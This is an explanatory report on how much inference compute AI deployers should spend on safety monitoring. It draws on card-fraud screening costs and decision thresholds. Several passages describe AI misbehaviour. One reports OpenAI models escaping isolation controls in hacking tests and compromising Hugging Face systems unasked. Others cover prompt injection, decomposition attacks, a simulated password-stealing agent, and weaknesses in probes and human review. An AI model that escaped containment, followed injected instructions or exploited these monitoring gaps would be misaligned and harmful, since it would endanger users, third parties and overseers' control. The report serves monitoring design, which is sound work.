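# How much inference compute deployers should spend on safety monitoring

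## Safety monitoring and card payments: the basic terms

An organisation that runs an AI model pays for computing power every time the model produces text, and each check on that text costs extra. In safety monitoring, software or people examine the model's inputs, reasoning, actions or outputs while it is in use, to catch misuse or harmful behaviour. If the organisation buys too little monitoring, harm gets through that a better monitor would have caught. If it buys too much, it spends money and scarce chips on reading harmless conversations and, depending on how it uses the results, may also obstruct users who have done nothing wrong.

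OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that a new monitoring system for the company's most capable models uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. The 20% figure is the monitoring overhead. At that rate, monitoring a job that costs $100 to run adds $20. The estimate is for internal training and evaluation work, and it varies considerably between workloads. As The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) points out, OpenAI did not say how much of its compute the system covers, so the estimate does not show what share of its total computing bill goes on monitoring. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring.

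### Who monitors, and for what

A deployer is an organisation that runs an AI model for users or for its own work. Some documents define the term more narrowly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses it only for organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users, and treats the "inference providers" that host and run the models as a separate group. The wider sense is more useful for budgeting, because a developer that uses its own model to work on its own code has no outside users but still faces the same kind of monitoring costs and some of the same risks.

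Some of those risks come from users. A user may want help breaking into a computer network or making a weapon, and may try to hide that goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies one way of doing this, the decomposition attack, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent.

Other risks come from agents, which are language models that run in a loop. At each step, the model reads everything so far and produces either text or an instruction to a tool, such as a web browser or a mail program, whose output is added to what the model reads next. Agents can take actions that nobody authorised. In the summer of 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, though nobody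 had told them to target it. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider can also turn an agent against its user by hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read. Agents also make plain mistakes, and the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, lists these among the things that overseers may need to detect.

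Monitoring is one of several defences. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training methods not robust enough to rely on alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed-off computing environment). The benefit of spending another dollar on monitoring therefore depends partly on how much the other defences already stop.

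A monitor that finds something suspicious can trigger four kinds of response. The mildest is to log the case for later. OpenAI's earlier system for its internal coding agents took roughly this approach, checking sessions after they had ended and sending suspicious ones to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). An alert brings the case to someone's attention immediately or almost immediately. A pause halts the activity while people investigate. OpenAI describes a newer system in which it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The most drastic response is a block, which stops the model's reply or ends the session without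 waiting for a person.

The choice of response matters because many harms are over quickly. Pramod and colleagues describe a simulated agent session in which the agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 comes too late to stop the theft, though it might still be useful if it leads the deployer to ban an account or close a loophole. A flag at message 1 comes before the agent has done anything wrong, and a deployer that acted on flags like that would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

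### Tokens, probes and LLM monitors

Language models process text as tokens, each typically a word or part of one. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes a round of computation, so a deployer's costs rise with the number of tokens its models read and write. The cost of a monitor that is itself a language model rises in the same way.

For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight set in training, adds up the results for each token, and averages these sums over all the tokens. If the average passes a threshold, the deployer treats the case as suspicious. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds only its own small calculation. But probes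 can be brittle. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Averaging is one reason, because a few dangerous lines in a very long document barely change the average.

A large language model (LLM) monitor is a separate model that reads a conversation, or a record of an agent's actions, and judges it. The deployer can give it written rules and ask for a verdict or a score. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by three settings: which part of the record it sees, how often it runs, and how it turns what it sees into a suspicion score. The first two directly affect the cost. If the monitor rereads the whole conversation after every new message, the deployer may pay for the early messages many times. Monitors range in price from almost nothing for a probe to a doubling of the inference bill when a model as capable as the one it watches reads everything.

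Deployers can combine the two in a cascade, a sequence of monitors in which those that use little compute check every case and pass only suspicious ones to monitors that use more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. The share of cases that one stage passes to the next is its escalation rate. If a probe sends 2% of sessions to an LLM monitor, the deployer pays for the LLM monitor on only those sessions.

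Coverage is the share of a deployer's traffic that any monitor examines. It can be low because the deployer prioritizes some traffic over the rest. Before August 2026, for example, OpenAI concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest, and some training runs and other uses of its models with tools went unmonitored. Coverage can also be high when most traffic gets little scrutiny. A deployer that runs a probe on every token has 100% coverage, even if more capable monitors never examine 98% of the sessions.

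### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a deployer handles 1,000,000 sessions in a week and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 0.01%. The deployer's monitor has 90% recall, meaning it catches 90% of the harmful sessions, and a 1% false positive rate, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The monitor catches 90 harmful sessions and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, so its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is about 0.9%. A reviewer who opened flags at random would go through more than a hundred, on average, for each harmful session.

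In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

When harm is rare and most flags are false, precision is approximately recall × base rate ÷ false positive rate. Improving recall does little for precision because even 100% recall would raise it only to about 1%. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more, as the table shows for the same million sessions.

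| False positive rate | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The table holds recall at 90% throughout, which is optimistic. A deployer that raises a monitor's threshold to reduce false flags will normally miss more harmful sessions too. Keeping recall high and false flags low usually takes a better monitor, which tends to cost more.

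These figures also affect how to read test results. Pramod and colleagues measure recall with the false positive rate held below 10%, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compare monitors at rates between 0.1% and 10%. Such ranges are reasonable for ranking monitors, but a deployer that blocked every flagged session at a 10% rate would turn away about 100,000 innocent ones a week in the example. Test sets also contain a far larger share of harmful sessions than real traffic does, which raises a monitor's precision. On a test set that was half harmful, the 1% monitor would have a precision of nearly 99%.

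It is harder to establish how rare harm is in practice. Tarre reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of records in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one for every 10,000 records. This flag rate can differ from the base rate of harm, because some of the alerts may have been false and the count excludes whatever the monitor missed.

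Because harmful inputs are rare, nearly all the compute a deployer uses for monitoring goes to harmless sessions. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute use of their two-stage monitors from harmless inputs alone, assuming that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic.

Human reviewers cost more than compute and are scarcer. Review capacity is the number of flagged cases that people can examine in a given time. If each flag took five minutes to review, the 10,089 flags in the example would take about 840 hours, or a 40-hour week for 21 people. A deployer with three reviewers would have to leave most flags unread, add another automated stage before human review, or raise the threshold and accept more misses.

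To judge whether monitoring is worthwhile, the deployer needs to estimate expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. Suppose each harmful session, left alone, has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, for an expected loss of $10,000. The 10 sessions that the monitor misses then carry an expected loss of $100,000, and the 90 that it catches would have carried $900,000. If the deployer acts on those 90 in time, monitoring is worth up to $900,000 a week. The deployer must weigh that against the compute, the reviewers' wages and the annoyance to thousands of innocent users. The 1% and the $1 million are invented, and a real deployer may have very little evidence for estimating either figure.

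### How a card payment works

Payment firms have dealt with the same kind of problem for decades. A card payment has four main parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer (the cardholder's bank) and the acquirer (the merchant's bank). Card schemes such as Visa and Mastercard are not banks but run the network that connects these parties, as Payment Expert's *The four-party card model* (2026) explains. The Payment Systems Regulator's *What happens when a consumer uses a debit or credit card*, a British guide, describes the steps. The merchant sends a request to its acquirer, which forwards it through the card scheme to the issuer. In the next step, called authorisation, the issuer checks the account and approves or declines the payment, sometimes after asking for extra proof that the customer is genuine. The answer goes back through the acquirer to the merchant, and the acquirer pays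 the merchant that day or later. The issuer carries most of the risk of fraud and default, according to *Key stakeholders in card payments* from OeNB, Austria's central bank, and that risk is one of the usual justifications for the interchange fee that the acquirer generally pays the issuer. Britain caps this fee at 0.2% for consumer debit cards, so an issuer earns at most 10 pence from it on a £50 purchase, which leaves little room for expensive checks. If the cardholder later disputes a payment, the issuer can start a chargeback, which the online guide *Card Network Processing* defines as a forced reversal of the transaction. The opposite error to approving a fraudulent payment is a false decline, in which the issuer or merchant refuses a legitimate payment because it looked fraudulent.

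Card payments are a useful comparison because card issuers, like large AI deployers, handle far more cases than people could review individually. Fraud is rare among payments, as harm is among AI sessions, so a false positive rate that sounds low can still inconvenience many honest customers. Issuers and deployers also face adversaries who adapt, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their improved probes do little to stop attackers who keep changing their prompts until one gets through.

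## How payment firms screen transactions and what they spend

When a customer pays by card online, the merchant and the card issuer may run up to five kinds of check: fixed rules, a fraud score, a request for extra proof of identity, a review by a person and, if the cardholder later complains, a dispute. The rules and the score are automatic and cost so little that issuers can afford to run them on every payment. Reviews and disputes take staff time, and one case can cost many dollars.

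### Automatic checks

Screening starts with the rules. The merchant's software may reject an order because the card's security code is missing, the billing address does not match the card, or the customer is on a blocklist. If the order passes, the payment request goes to the issuer, whose system checks that the account is open, that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen, and that the balance covers $120. Each rule takes a few fields from the request and returns a yes or a no almost instantly. But a thief who has complete card details and keeps purchases small can pass all of these checks.

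To catch that thief, the issuer also computes a fraud score. A statistical model combines the details of the purchase with the card's recent history to produce a score that rises with the estimated chance of fraud. Headphones are an ordinary purchase, but they would score higher if bought at three in the morning, especially on a card used only for groceries for a year until a $1 payment to an unfamiliar website ten minutes earlier. The issuer approves payments with low scores, declines those with very high scores and treats the rest as doubtful. It sets the cut-offs according to what each kind of mistake costs.

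The US Federal Reserve, in a clarification published in the Federal Register (2015), treats scoring a transaction as part of authorising it, like checking the balance, because the issuer uses the score before it approves or declines the payment. The model has only a fraction of a second because the customer is waiting at the checkout.

Scoring of this kind dates from the early 1990s. Before then, issuers relied on hand-written rules and on staff who reviewed lists of unusual transactions, often after the money was gone. In 1992 HNC Software released Falcon, which scored card transactions with a neural network, a model that learns from past examples how to weigh and combine its inputs. Issuers no longer had to write a rule for every new type of fraud. In the mid-2000s Visa began scoring payments across its whole network, so that fraud at one bank could raise the scores of similar payments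 at others.

By 2009, large US debit card issuers reported transaction monitoring more often than any other fraud-prevention activity, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2012). Such monitoring covers neural networks and automated risk scoring, and the median issuer spent about 0.7 cents per transaction on it.

If a purchase looks doubtful, the issuer can ask the customer for more proof, usually a one-time passcode or an approval in the bank's app. Online, this often happens through the 3-D Secure protocol, which runs just before the authorisation request, so the checks do not always come in the order given here. The extra step takes a genuine customer perhaps half a minute, and some abandon the purchase. The share of payments checked this way depends on the country. European rules require extra authentication for online payments by default,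 with exemptions, while US firms mostly choose when to use it.

*Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes how criminals get around the passcodes by tricking customers into handing them over. The criminals then use the codes to make purchases or to load the card into a digital wallet. The average loss in a case of remote purchase fraud (the use of stolen card details online, by phone or by post) fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, and UK Finance credits the extra checks with reducing losses per case. Over the same period the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses fell only slightly, from £432 million to £424 million.

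### Manual review, refused orders and disputes

After the issuer approves the payment, the merchant can still delay shipping the headphones while an employee reviews the order. The reviewer might compare it with the customer's earlier purchases, look up the delivery address or phone the customer. The review may take only minutes, but the order can wait in a queue for hours. Several online merchants told the Federal Reserve Board that combining manual and automated review had reduced their fraud rates to or below those of in-person card payments at other merchants.

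It is uncertain how many orders people review. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,278 people who work on payments and fraud for merchants in 37 countries. Visa Acceptance Solutions, which sells fraud-screening tools, commissioned the report with Verifi, another Visa company. On average, respondents said that people screened 21% of their online orders, down from 25% in 2024, and declined 18% of the orders they screened. Multiplying these averages suggests that reviewers declined about 3.8% of all orders. Merchants rejected 5.2% of all orders on suspicion of fraud, so if the multiplication is roughly right, most rejections followed a human decision. Reviewers approved more than four-fifths of the orders they screened, so most of their time goes to orders that the merchant ships.

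These numbers are probably rough, because the same respondents said that 3.5% of the orders they accepted were fraudulent. The Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, which reports a compulsory survey of large US debit card issuers, implies a rate of about 0.2% for remote debit payments, nearly 20 times lower. Part of the gap could be real, since the merchants' survey covers other countries and other means of payment, but much of it probably comes from respondents who guessed or who counted other kinds of abuse as fraud. The 21% also applies only to online orders, while about two-thirds of US debit payments are made in person, where the customer leaves with the goods.

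Members of the Merchant Risk Council gave quite different answers from other merchants with online revenue above $50 million:

| | Council members | Other large merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Orders screened by software | 83% | 52% |
| Orders screened by people | 8% | 22% |
| Orders rejected on suspicion of fraud | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Accepted orders that proved fraudulent | 0.3% | 4.0% |

Members use software more and people less than the other merchants do, and they report less fraud and fewer refusals. This is weak evidence that good automatic screening can replace a lot of manual review. Only about 60 members answered the fraud questions, and they were more likely than the other merchants to be North American and to sell digital goods. The members' figure for manual review also varies from year to year, and was 3% a year earlier.

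False declines are even harder to count, because a merchant that rejects an order rarely learns that the customer was genuine. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, 65% of respondents put their rate of false positives between 2% and 10%, and another 13% put it higher. These answers are hard to reconcile with an average rejection rate of 5.2%. If they are shares of all orders, many merchants wrongly reject a larger share of orders than the average merchant rejects in total. Some respondents may instead have estimated the share of rejected orders that were genuine, which is usually much larger. The survey's sponsors also sell products that promise fewer false declines. The Federal Reserve Board figures cover only completed purchases, so they cannot be used to measure false declines.

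If the headphones ship and the cardholder disputes the charge, perhaps weeks later, the dispute process is the final check. The merchant may respond with evidence such as the delivery address, item details and the customer's IP address, and the outcome determines who bears the loss. Merchants told the Merchant Risk Council that they won about 17% of disputes over alleged fraud. They also attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to customers who had made the purchase themselves, and estimated that each of those cost $82 to resolve. By comparison, the average fraudulent US debit payment causes a loss of $78.

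Disputes are slow and expensive, but issuers learn from them which frauds the earlier checks missed, and can use those cases to train the next version of the score. Cardholders have a clear reason to report missing money. AI deployers get much less of this information. Someone whose password an AI agent helped to steal will probably never find out which model was involved or complain to the company that ran it.

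### What US issuers spend and lose

The most useful cost data come from Regulation II, the US rule that caps debit card fees for large issuers. It requires banks and other issuers with at least $10 billion in assets to report their costs and fraud losses every two years. The latest results, published in December 2025, cover 166 issuers in 2023.

About one debit payment in 930 was fraudulent. Fraud losses averaged 8.6 cents per payment across all payments, of which merchants bore 4.3 cents, issuers 2.4 cents and cardholders 1.9 cents. Issuers spent 2.8 cents per payment on fraud prevention, which is about $1.17 for every dollar they lost themselves but only 33 cents for every dollar of total losses. Which ratio to use depends on whose losses issuers ought to count, and liability rules encourage issuers to count only their own.

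Both ratios leave out a good deal. The biggest omission on the issuers' side is the cost of scoring transactions. The Federal Reserve Board treats real-time transaction monitoring as part of authorisation, so its cost is included in the 4.1 cents that issuers spent on authorising, clearing and settling the average payment. Even if all 4.1 cents went on monitoring, which is impossible, issuers' total would be 6.9 cents, or 80 cents per dollar of losses to all parties. Adding only the 0.7 cents that the median issuer reported for monitoring in 2009 instead gives a more realistic total of 3.5 cents, or about 41 cents per dollar, although that sum mixes a median with an average from 14 years later.

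The ratios also leave out everything merchants spend, including the wages of people who review orders. Merchants raised a similar objection when the Federal Reserve Board set its rules, arguing that it had failed to account for their fraud-prevention costs. The ratios also exclude sales lost to false declines and the time cardholders spend checking statements. However, the 2.8 cents include some costs other than screening, such as data security and answering customers' questions about fraud.

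Sellers of fraud-detection software try to fill some of these gaps with estimates of the "true cost of fraud", which typically add fees, staff time and replacement goods to the loss itself. Those costs are real, but if the staff time includes prevention work, hiring more reviewers raises a merchant's "cost of fraud", and the seller can then cite the higher figure as a reason to spend more on prevention.

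The ratio of spending to losses also doesn't measure value for money, because the losses are only those that remain after prevention. An issuer could have a high ratio because excellent screening keeps its losses small, or because it wastes its budget in a line of business with little fraud. A better test is how much fraud another cent of spending would stop, which the survey does not measure.

The table below shows how spending per payment varies with risk. Single-message payments run on networks that traditionally required a PIN, and dual-message payments run on networks that traditionally required a signature. Prepaid cards, which hold money loaded in advance, are counted separately.

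| Type of payment | Share fraudulent | Losses to all parties | Issuers' prevention spending | Spending per $1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.025% | 3.2 cents | 2.3 cents | 72 cents |
| Dual-message | 0.124% | 8.8 cents | 2.8 cents | 32 cents |
| Prepaid | 1.116% | $1.12 | 16.6 cents | 15 cents |

Fraud is about 45 times as common on prepaid cards as on single-message payments, and losses per payment are 35 times as high, but issuers spend only seven times as much on prevention. One possible reason is that part of the cost of prevention is fixed. Another is that issuers adopt the cheap measures first, and further ones stop less fraud per dollar. A third is that cardholders bear 56% of the losses on prepaid cards, so issuers have less reason to prevent them. The data are consistent with all three.

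Smaller issuers also appear to spend more per payment on fraud prevention. Issuers with more than 100 million transactions a year spent 2.8 cents per payment, whereas those with fewer than 1 million spent 12.9 cents. The second figure is unreliable because many of the smallest issuers did not report these costs, but it would fit with a fraud team and its software having a fixed cost. A small AI deployer that builds its own monitoring could also end up spending more per request.

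The 2.8 cents are about 0.06% of the value of an average payment, which was $48.86, but 22% of the 12.7 cents that the payment cost the issuer, including fraud losses. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is more comparable to the second percentage because it is also measured against running costs, not the value of the work done. The two numbers are close by coincidence, and the payments figure leaves out real-time scoring. Still, monitoring that adds a lot to a computing bill may cost little compared with the value of what the computing produces.

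Fraud has grown despite the spending. In 2009 about 0.04% of debit payments at large issuers were fraudulent, and losses were around 4 cents per payment. Both figures had more than doubled by 2023. Much of the increase came with the move to online shopping, where a thief needs only the card details. Remote purchases rose from under 10% of debit payments to 34%, while chip cards made fraud in shops harder. Issuers also spent more on prevention in 2023 than in 2011, but that does not mean the extra spending failed, since it makes sense to spend more when attacks increase.

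### How much fraud gets through

UK Finance estimates that firms in Britain stopped £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud in 2025 and missed £595 million, so screening caught about 69% by value. The figure for stopped fraud is less reliable, because a criminal who fails with one card and tries three more may add to it each time. UK Finance also has an interest in the figures. It represents the banks, its report argues that technology and telecoms companies should pay more towards fighting fraud, and its partners on the report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, sell fraud-detection software.

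Fraud losses on British cards fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. The US rate for debit cards in 2023 was 17.6 cents per $100, about three times the 2025 British rate, though the two countries do not count exactly the same things.

Fraud across all payment types in the European Economic Area totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, or around 0.002% of the value of transactions, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). The percentage is so low mainly because the transaction total includes bank transfers, some of them very large ones between companies. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports losses of €1.3 billion on cards and €2.2 billion on transfers. The European Banking Authority finds that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that criminals increasingly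 manipulate people into making the payment themselves.

None of these systems eliminates fraud, in large part because checking costs money. If a reviewer who costs $30 an hour spent four minutes on every US debit payment, each review would cost $2, about 23 times the 8.6 cents currently lost to fraud on the average payment. Even a perfect additional check on every payment could save an average of at most 8.6 cents per payment in direct losses. A check that costs a tenth of a cent might well be worth running on every payment, but human reviewers can look only at payments that a cheaper check has already flagged.

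The 8.6 cents, however, is the loss that remains with scoring in place. According to the British figures, firms stop more than £2 of card fraud for every £1 that gets through, so switching off cheap automatic scoring could multiply the losses.

Issuers can easily calculate the most that checking a payment is worth because they have records of their losses and a single payment can do only limited damage. An AI deployer may see a million harmless sessions and still know little about how much damage the worst session could do. The average loss in its records could then be far too low, and a budget based on that average would be too small.

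Another reason merchants tolerate some fraud is that stricter screening drives away good customers. Among members of the Merchant Risk Council, 51% said improving customer experience was their top priority in managing fraud, ahead of reducing fraud itself. Across all respondents, the share that put cutting operational costs first rose from 10% in 2024 to 29% in the latest survey. US rules also allow issuers to weigh costs against fraud reduction. An issuer may charge an extra cent per transaction for fraud prevention if it takes effective steps to reduce fraud and reviews them at least once a year. The Federal Reserve Board requires the review to consider cost-effectiveness, among other factors.

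## When to block, escalate or let pass

What to do with a case depends on the stakes as well as the score. A 10% chance of fraud is a good reason to stop a €1,000 transfer but not a €5 one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the usual way to decide: estimate the probability that the case is harmful, calculate the expected loss from each possible action, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

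Let p be the probability of harm, L the loss if a harmful case gets through, and B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the case pass then costs pL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B ÷ (B + L).

If approving a fraudulent payment costs the issuer $100 (L) and declining a legitimate one costs $10 (B), the issuer should decline when the chance of fraud is above B ÷ (L + B), which is 10 ÷ 110, or 9.1%. At a 5% chance of fraud, approving costs $5 on average and declining costs $9.50, so the issuer should approve. At 20%, approving costs $20 and declining costs $8, so the issuer should decline, even though four out of five such payments are legitimate. A 50% cut-off, the default in most classifiers, is right only when the two mistakes cost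 the same.

Strictly, L is the loss that blocking would prevent. If a blocked user can get the same help from another model within minutes, L may be small even if the harm is serious.

### Paying for a closer look

The issuer can also have someone review the payment. Suppose a review costs $3 and always gives the right answer. Reviewing then costs less than approving when 100p is more than $3, so when p is above 3%, and less than declining when 10(1 − p) is more than $3, so when p is below 70%. The issuer should approve when p is below 3%, review when it is between 3% and 70%, and decline when it is higher. In general, if a review costs R, the issuer should review when p is between R ÷ L and 1 − R ÷ B.

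| Loss from a miss (L) | Cost of a wrong block (B) | Cost of a review (R) | Block above, with no review | Review between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $3 | 9.1% | 3% and 70% |
| $100 | $10 | $1 | 9.1% | 1% and 90% |
| $100 | $10 | $6 | 9.1% | 6% and 40% |
| $1,000 | $10 | $3 | 1.0% | 0.3% and 70% |
| $20 | $10 | $3 | 33% | 15% and 70% |

Cheaper reviews widen the band at both ends. A larger payment moves only the lower end, because a perfect review and a block both stop the fraud, so the upper end depends only on R and B. In the $100 example, the band disappears once a review costs more than about $9.09, the expected cost of either blocking or approving at the 9.1% threshold.

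Reviewers' mistakes narrow the range in which review is worthwhile. If reviewers catch 80% of fraud and never stop a legitimate payment, a $3 review is worth its cost only when the probability of fraud is between 3.75% and 23%. Above 23%, blocking the payment outright is cheaper because of the fraud reviewers would miss. In a test by Anthropic, people approving a coding agent's commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, according to the website Hyrax. At that rate, a $3 review would never be worthwhile in this example. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer is available, but limited review capacity often means that none is.

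The loss from letting a case pass also depends on what happens next. A merchant can be more lenient if the card issuer is likely to catch the fraud anyway. In *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, Nanduri, Jia and colleagues describe a fraud system Microsoft built that accounts for later decisions by banks and manual reviewers. They credit it with $75 million in savings between 2016 and 2018 and fewer wrong rejections, though the system also included better fraud models.

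### Losses that differ from case to case

Missing a fraud can cost a few dollars or several thousand, so a single threshold for all payments will be wrong for most of them. Payment researchers therefore use example-dependent costs, in which each transaction has its own L. In Elkan's illustration, a bank earns 2% on a good payment it approves and loses the full amount on a fraudulent one. It loses $20 through customer annoyance when it refuses a good payment, and gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent one, because that may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%.

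*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version, in which the bank pays a fixed cost to investigate a suspicious transfer and contact the customer, whether or not the transfer is fraudulent. The threshold probability of fraud is that cost divided by the amount of the transfer, which is the lower end of the review band. If the investigation and call cost €10, a €1,000 transfer is worth investigating at any probability above 1%.

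In *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk* (2013), Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues tested the idea on payments from a large European card processor. They trained their models on payments from January to October 2012 and tested them on 125,000 payments from November and December. Of these, 600 were fraudulent, worth €148,562 in total. Each alert cost €2.50, and each missed fraud cost the amount of the payment.

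A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, brought the total cost down to €47,669 with an ordinary 50% cut-off. When the researchers set each payment's threshold according to its amount, the cost rose to €58,165. They suspected the cause was the model's scores, which greatly overestimated the chance of fraud in real traffic because half the payments in the training sample were fraudulent. After they corrected the scores, the cost fell to €36,634, 23% less than with the ordinary cut-off. This version caught almost 25% fewer frauds than one with a single cut-off tuned to minimise cost, but it was cheaper because it concentrated on the large ones.

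The researchers also tried assuming a loss of €250 for every missed fraud, which is very close to the average fraud in the test data. With the uncorrected scores, this still cost €67,977, about €10,000 more than using the actual amount in each case.

The sample came from a group of transactions with an unusually high fraud rate, so the savings might differ elsewhere. Amount-dependent decisions also saved more in Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten's *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015). On 236,735 European card payments, a random forest saved 64% of fraud losses with these decisions, compared with 33% with the ordinary cut-off. Both studies probably understate B, since they count only an administrative cost for a false alarm. Wallny's *False Positives in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) criticises earlier cost models for leaving out false declines and notes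 that many cardholders use a card less after one.

Choosing a monitor by the number of frauds it catches can be a mistake. In Höppner and colleagues' tests on one bank's data, the method that saved the most money scored worst on a standard measure that combines precision and recall. The payments industry often judges detectors by the money they save instead, as Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023) explain in *Value Detection Rate*.

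### What the two mistakes cost an AI deployer

If a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the user may lose a minute rephrasing it, or may give up and switch to another provider. If the user switches, B includes all the future revenue from that customer. Wrongly stopping an agent can cost more. An agent that halts five hours into an overnight job wastes the compute it has already used, and its owner may not notice until morning.

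Interruptions can also make the system less safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who must approve every command stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some turn off the permission prompts. A deployer that counts only the time lost to interruptions will set B too low.

The cost of a miss, L, varies even more. A miss might lead to an apology to a customer, a deleted database or an intrusion into another company's network. A payment request includes the amount at stake, but a prompt doesn't, so the deployer has to infer L from what the user is asking for and what the model can reach. Suppose a wrong block costs $10. If an agent can only read public documents, L might be $100, and the deployer should block when the probability of harm is at least 9.1%. If it can write to a production database, L might be $100,000, and the threshold would be 0.01%.

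*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) works through a small cost model for a language model that drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses them to the wrong person. An error that reaches a customer costs $50, and a false alarm costs $0.42 for 30 seconds of a senior employee's time. The threshold for flagging a draft is therefore an error probability of 0.42 ÷ 50.42, or 0.83%. It is this low because a false alarm leads only to a quick review. If each false alarm blocked a reply at a cost of $10, the threshold would be about 17%.

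Munigety assumes that 2% of drafts contain the error, so unchecked drafts cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries. The best monitor reduces this to $8.96, a saving of 99.1%. A fairer baseline is the cost of reviewing every draft, about $412, because the 2% error rate is above the 0.83% threshold and review would be better than no checks even without a monitor. The costs and the error rate are assumptions, and the monitor was tested only on GPT-2 small, a very old model, doing a simple sentence-completion task.

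More realistic error rates come from the automatic classifier that decides which actions Anthropic's coding agent may take. Anthropic's tests, as summarised by gu-log (2026), found that the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, while the full system wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, then over a million actions the full system would let through about 10 more harmful actions than the first stage alone, but would wrongly stop about 81,000 fewer harmless ones. The full system is therefore the better choice unless a miss does more than about 7,800 times as much harm as a wrong block. The ratio is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 examples.

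### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule works only if p is a true probability. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% are harmful. Many monitors rank cases well without being calibrated, and a deployer that applies a 9.1% threshold to their scores may block far too much or far too little.

One common cause is a difference in base rates. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors on records of AI agents, some of which go rogue. An LLM monitor caught 95.4% of the rogue records and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test records were rogue, a flagged record had about a 60% chance of being rogue. If only 0.01% of records were rogue, as in the first section's example, that chance would be 0.17%. With L = $100, B = $10 and a perfect $3 review, a deployer should review the first flag and let the second pass.

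Elkan gives a formula for correcting scores when only the base rate has changed. It is easiest to apply to odds, p ÷ (1 − p). If half the training sample was harmful, the deployer multiplies the odds from the score by the odds of harm in real traffic. In the 2013 fraud study, about 0.46% of the original training payments were fraudulent, so a score of 90% from a model trained on the half-fraudulent sample would correspond to a true probability of about 4%.

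Some models' scores are wrong in other ways, such as being too close to 0 or 1. If the scores still rank cases well, the deployer can set a cut-off without using probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a method that tries many cut-offs on labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. Munigety's monitor works this way, and its cut-off is a level of activation inside the model, not a probability. The method needs enough labelled harmful cases, which AI deployers often lack. It can also fit the cut-off too closely to past data. In the 2013 study, it raised one model's cost on new payments from €59,157 to €87,127.

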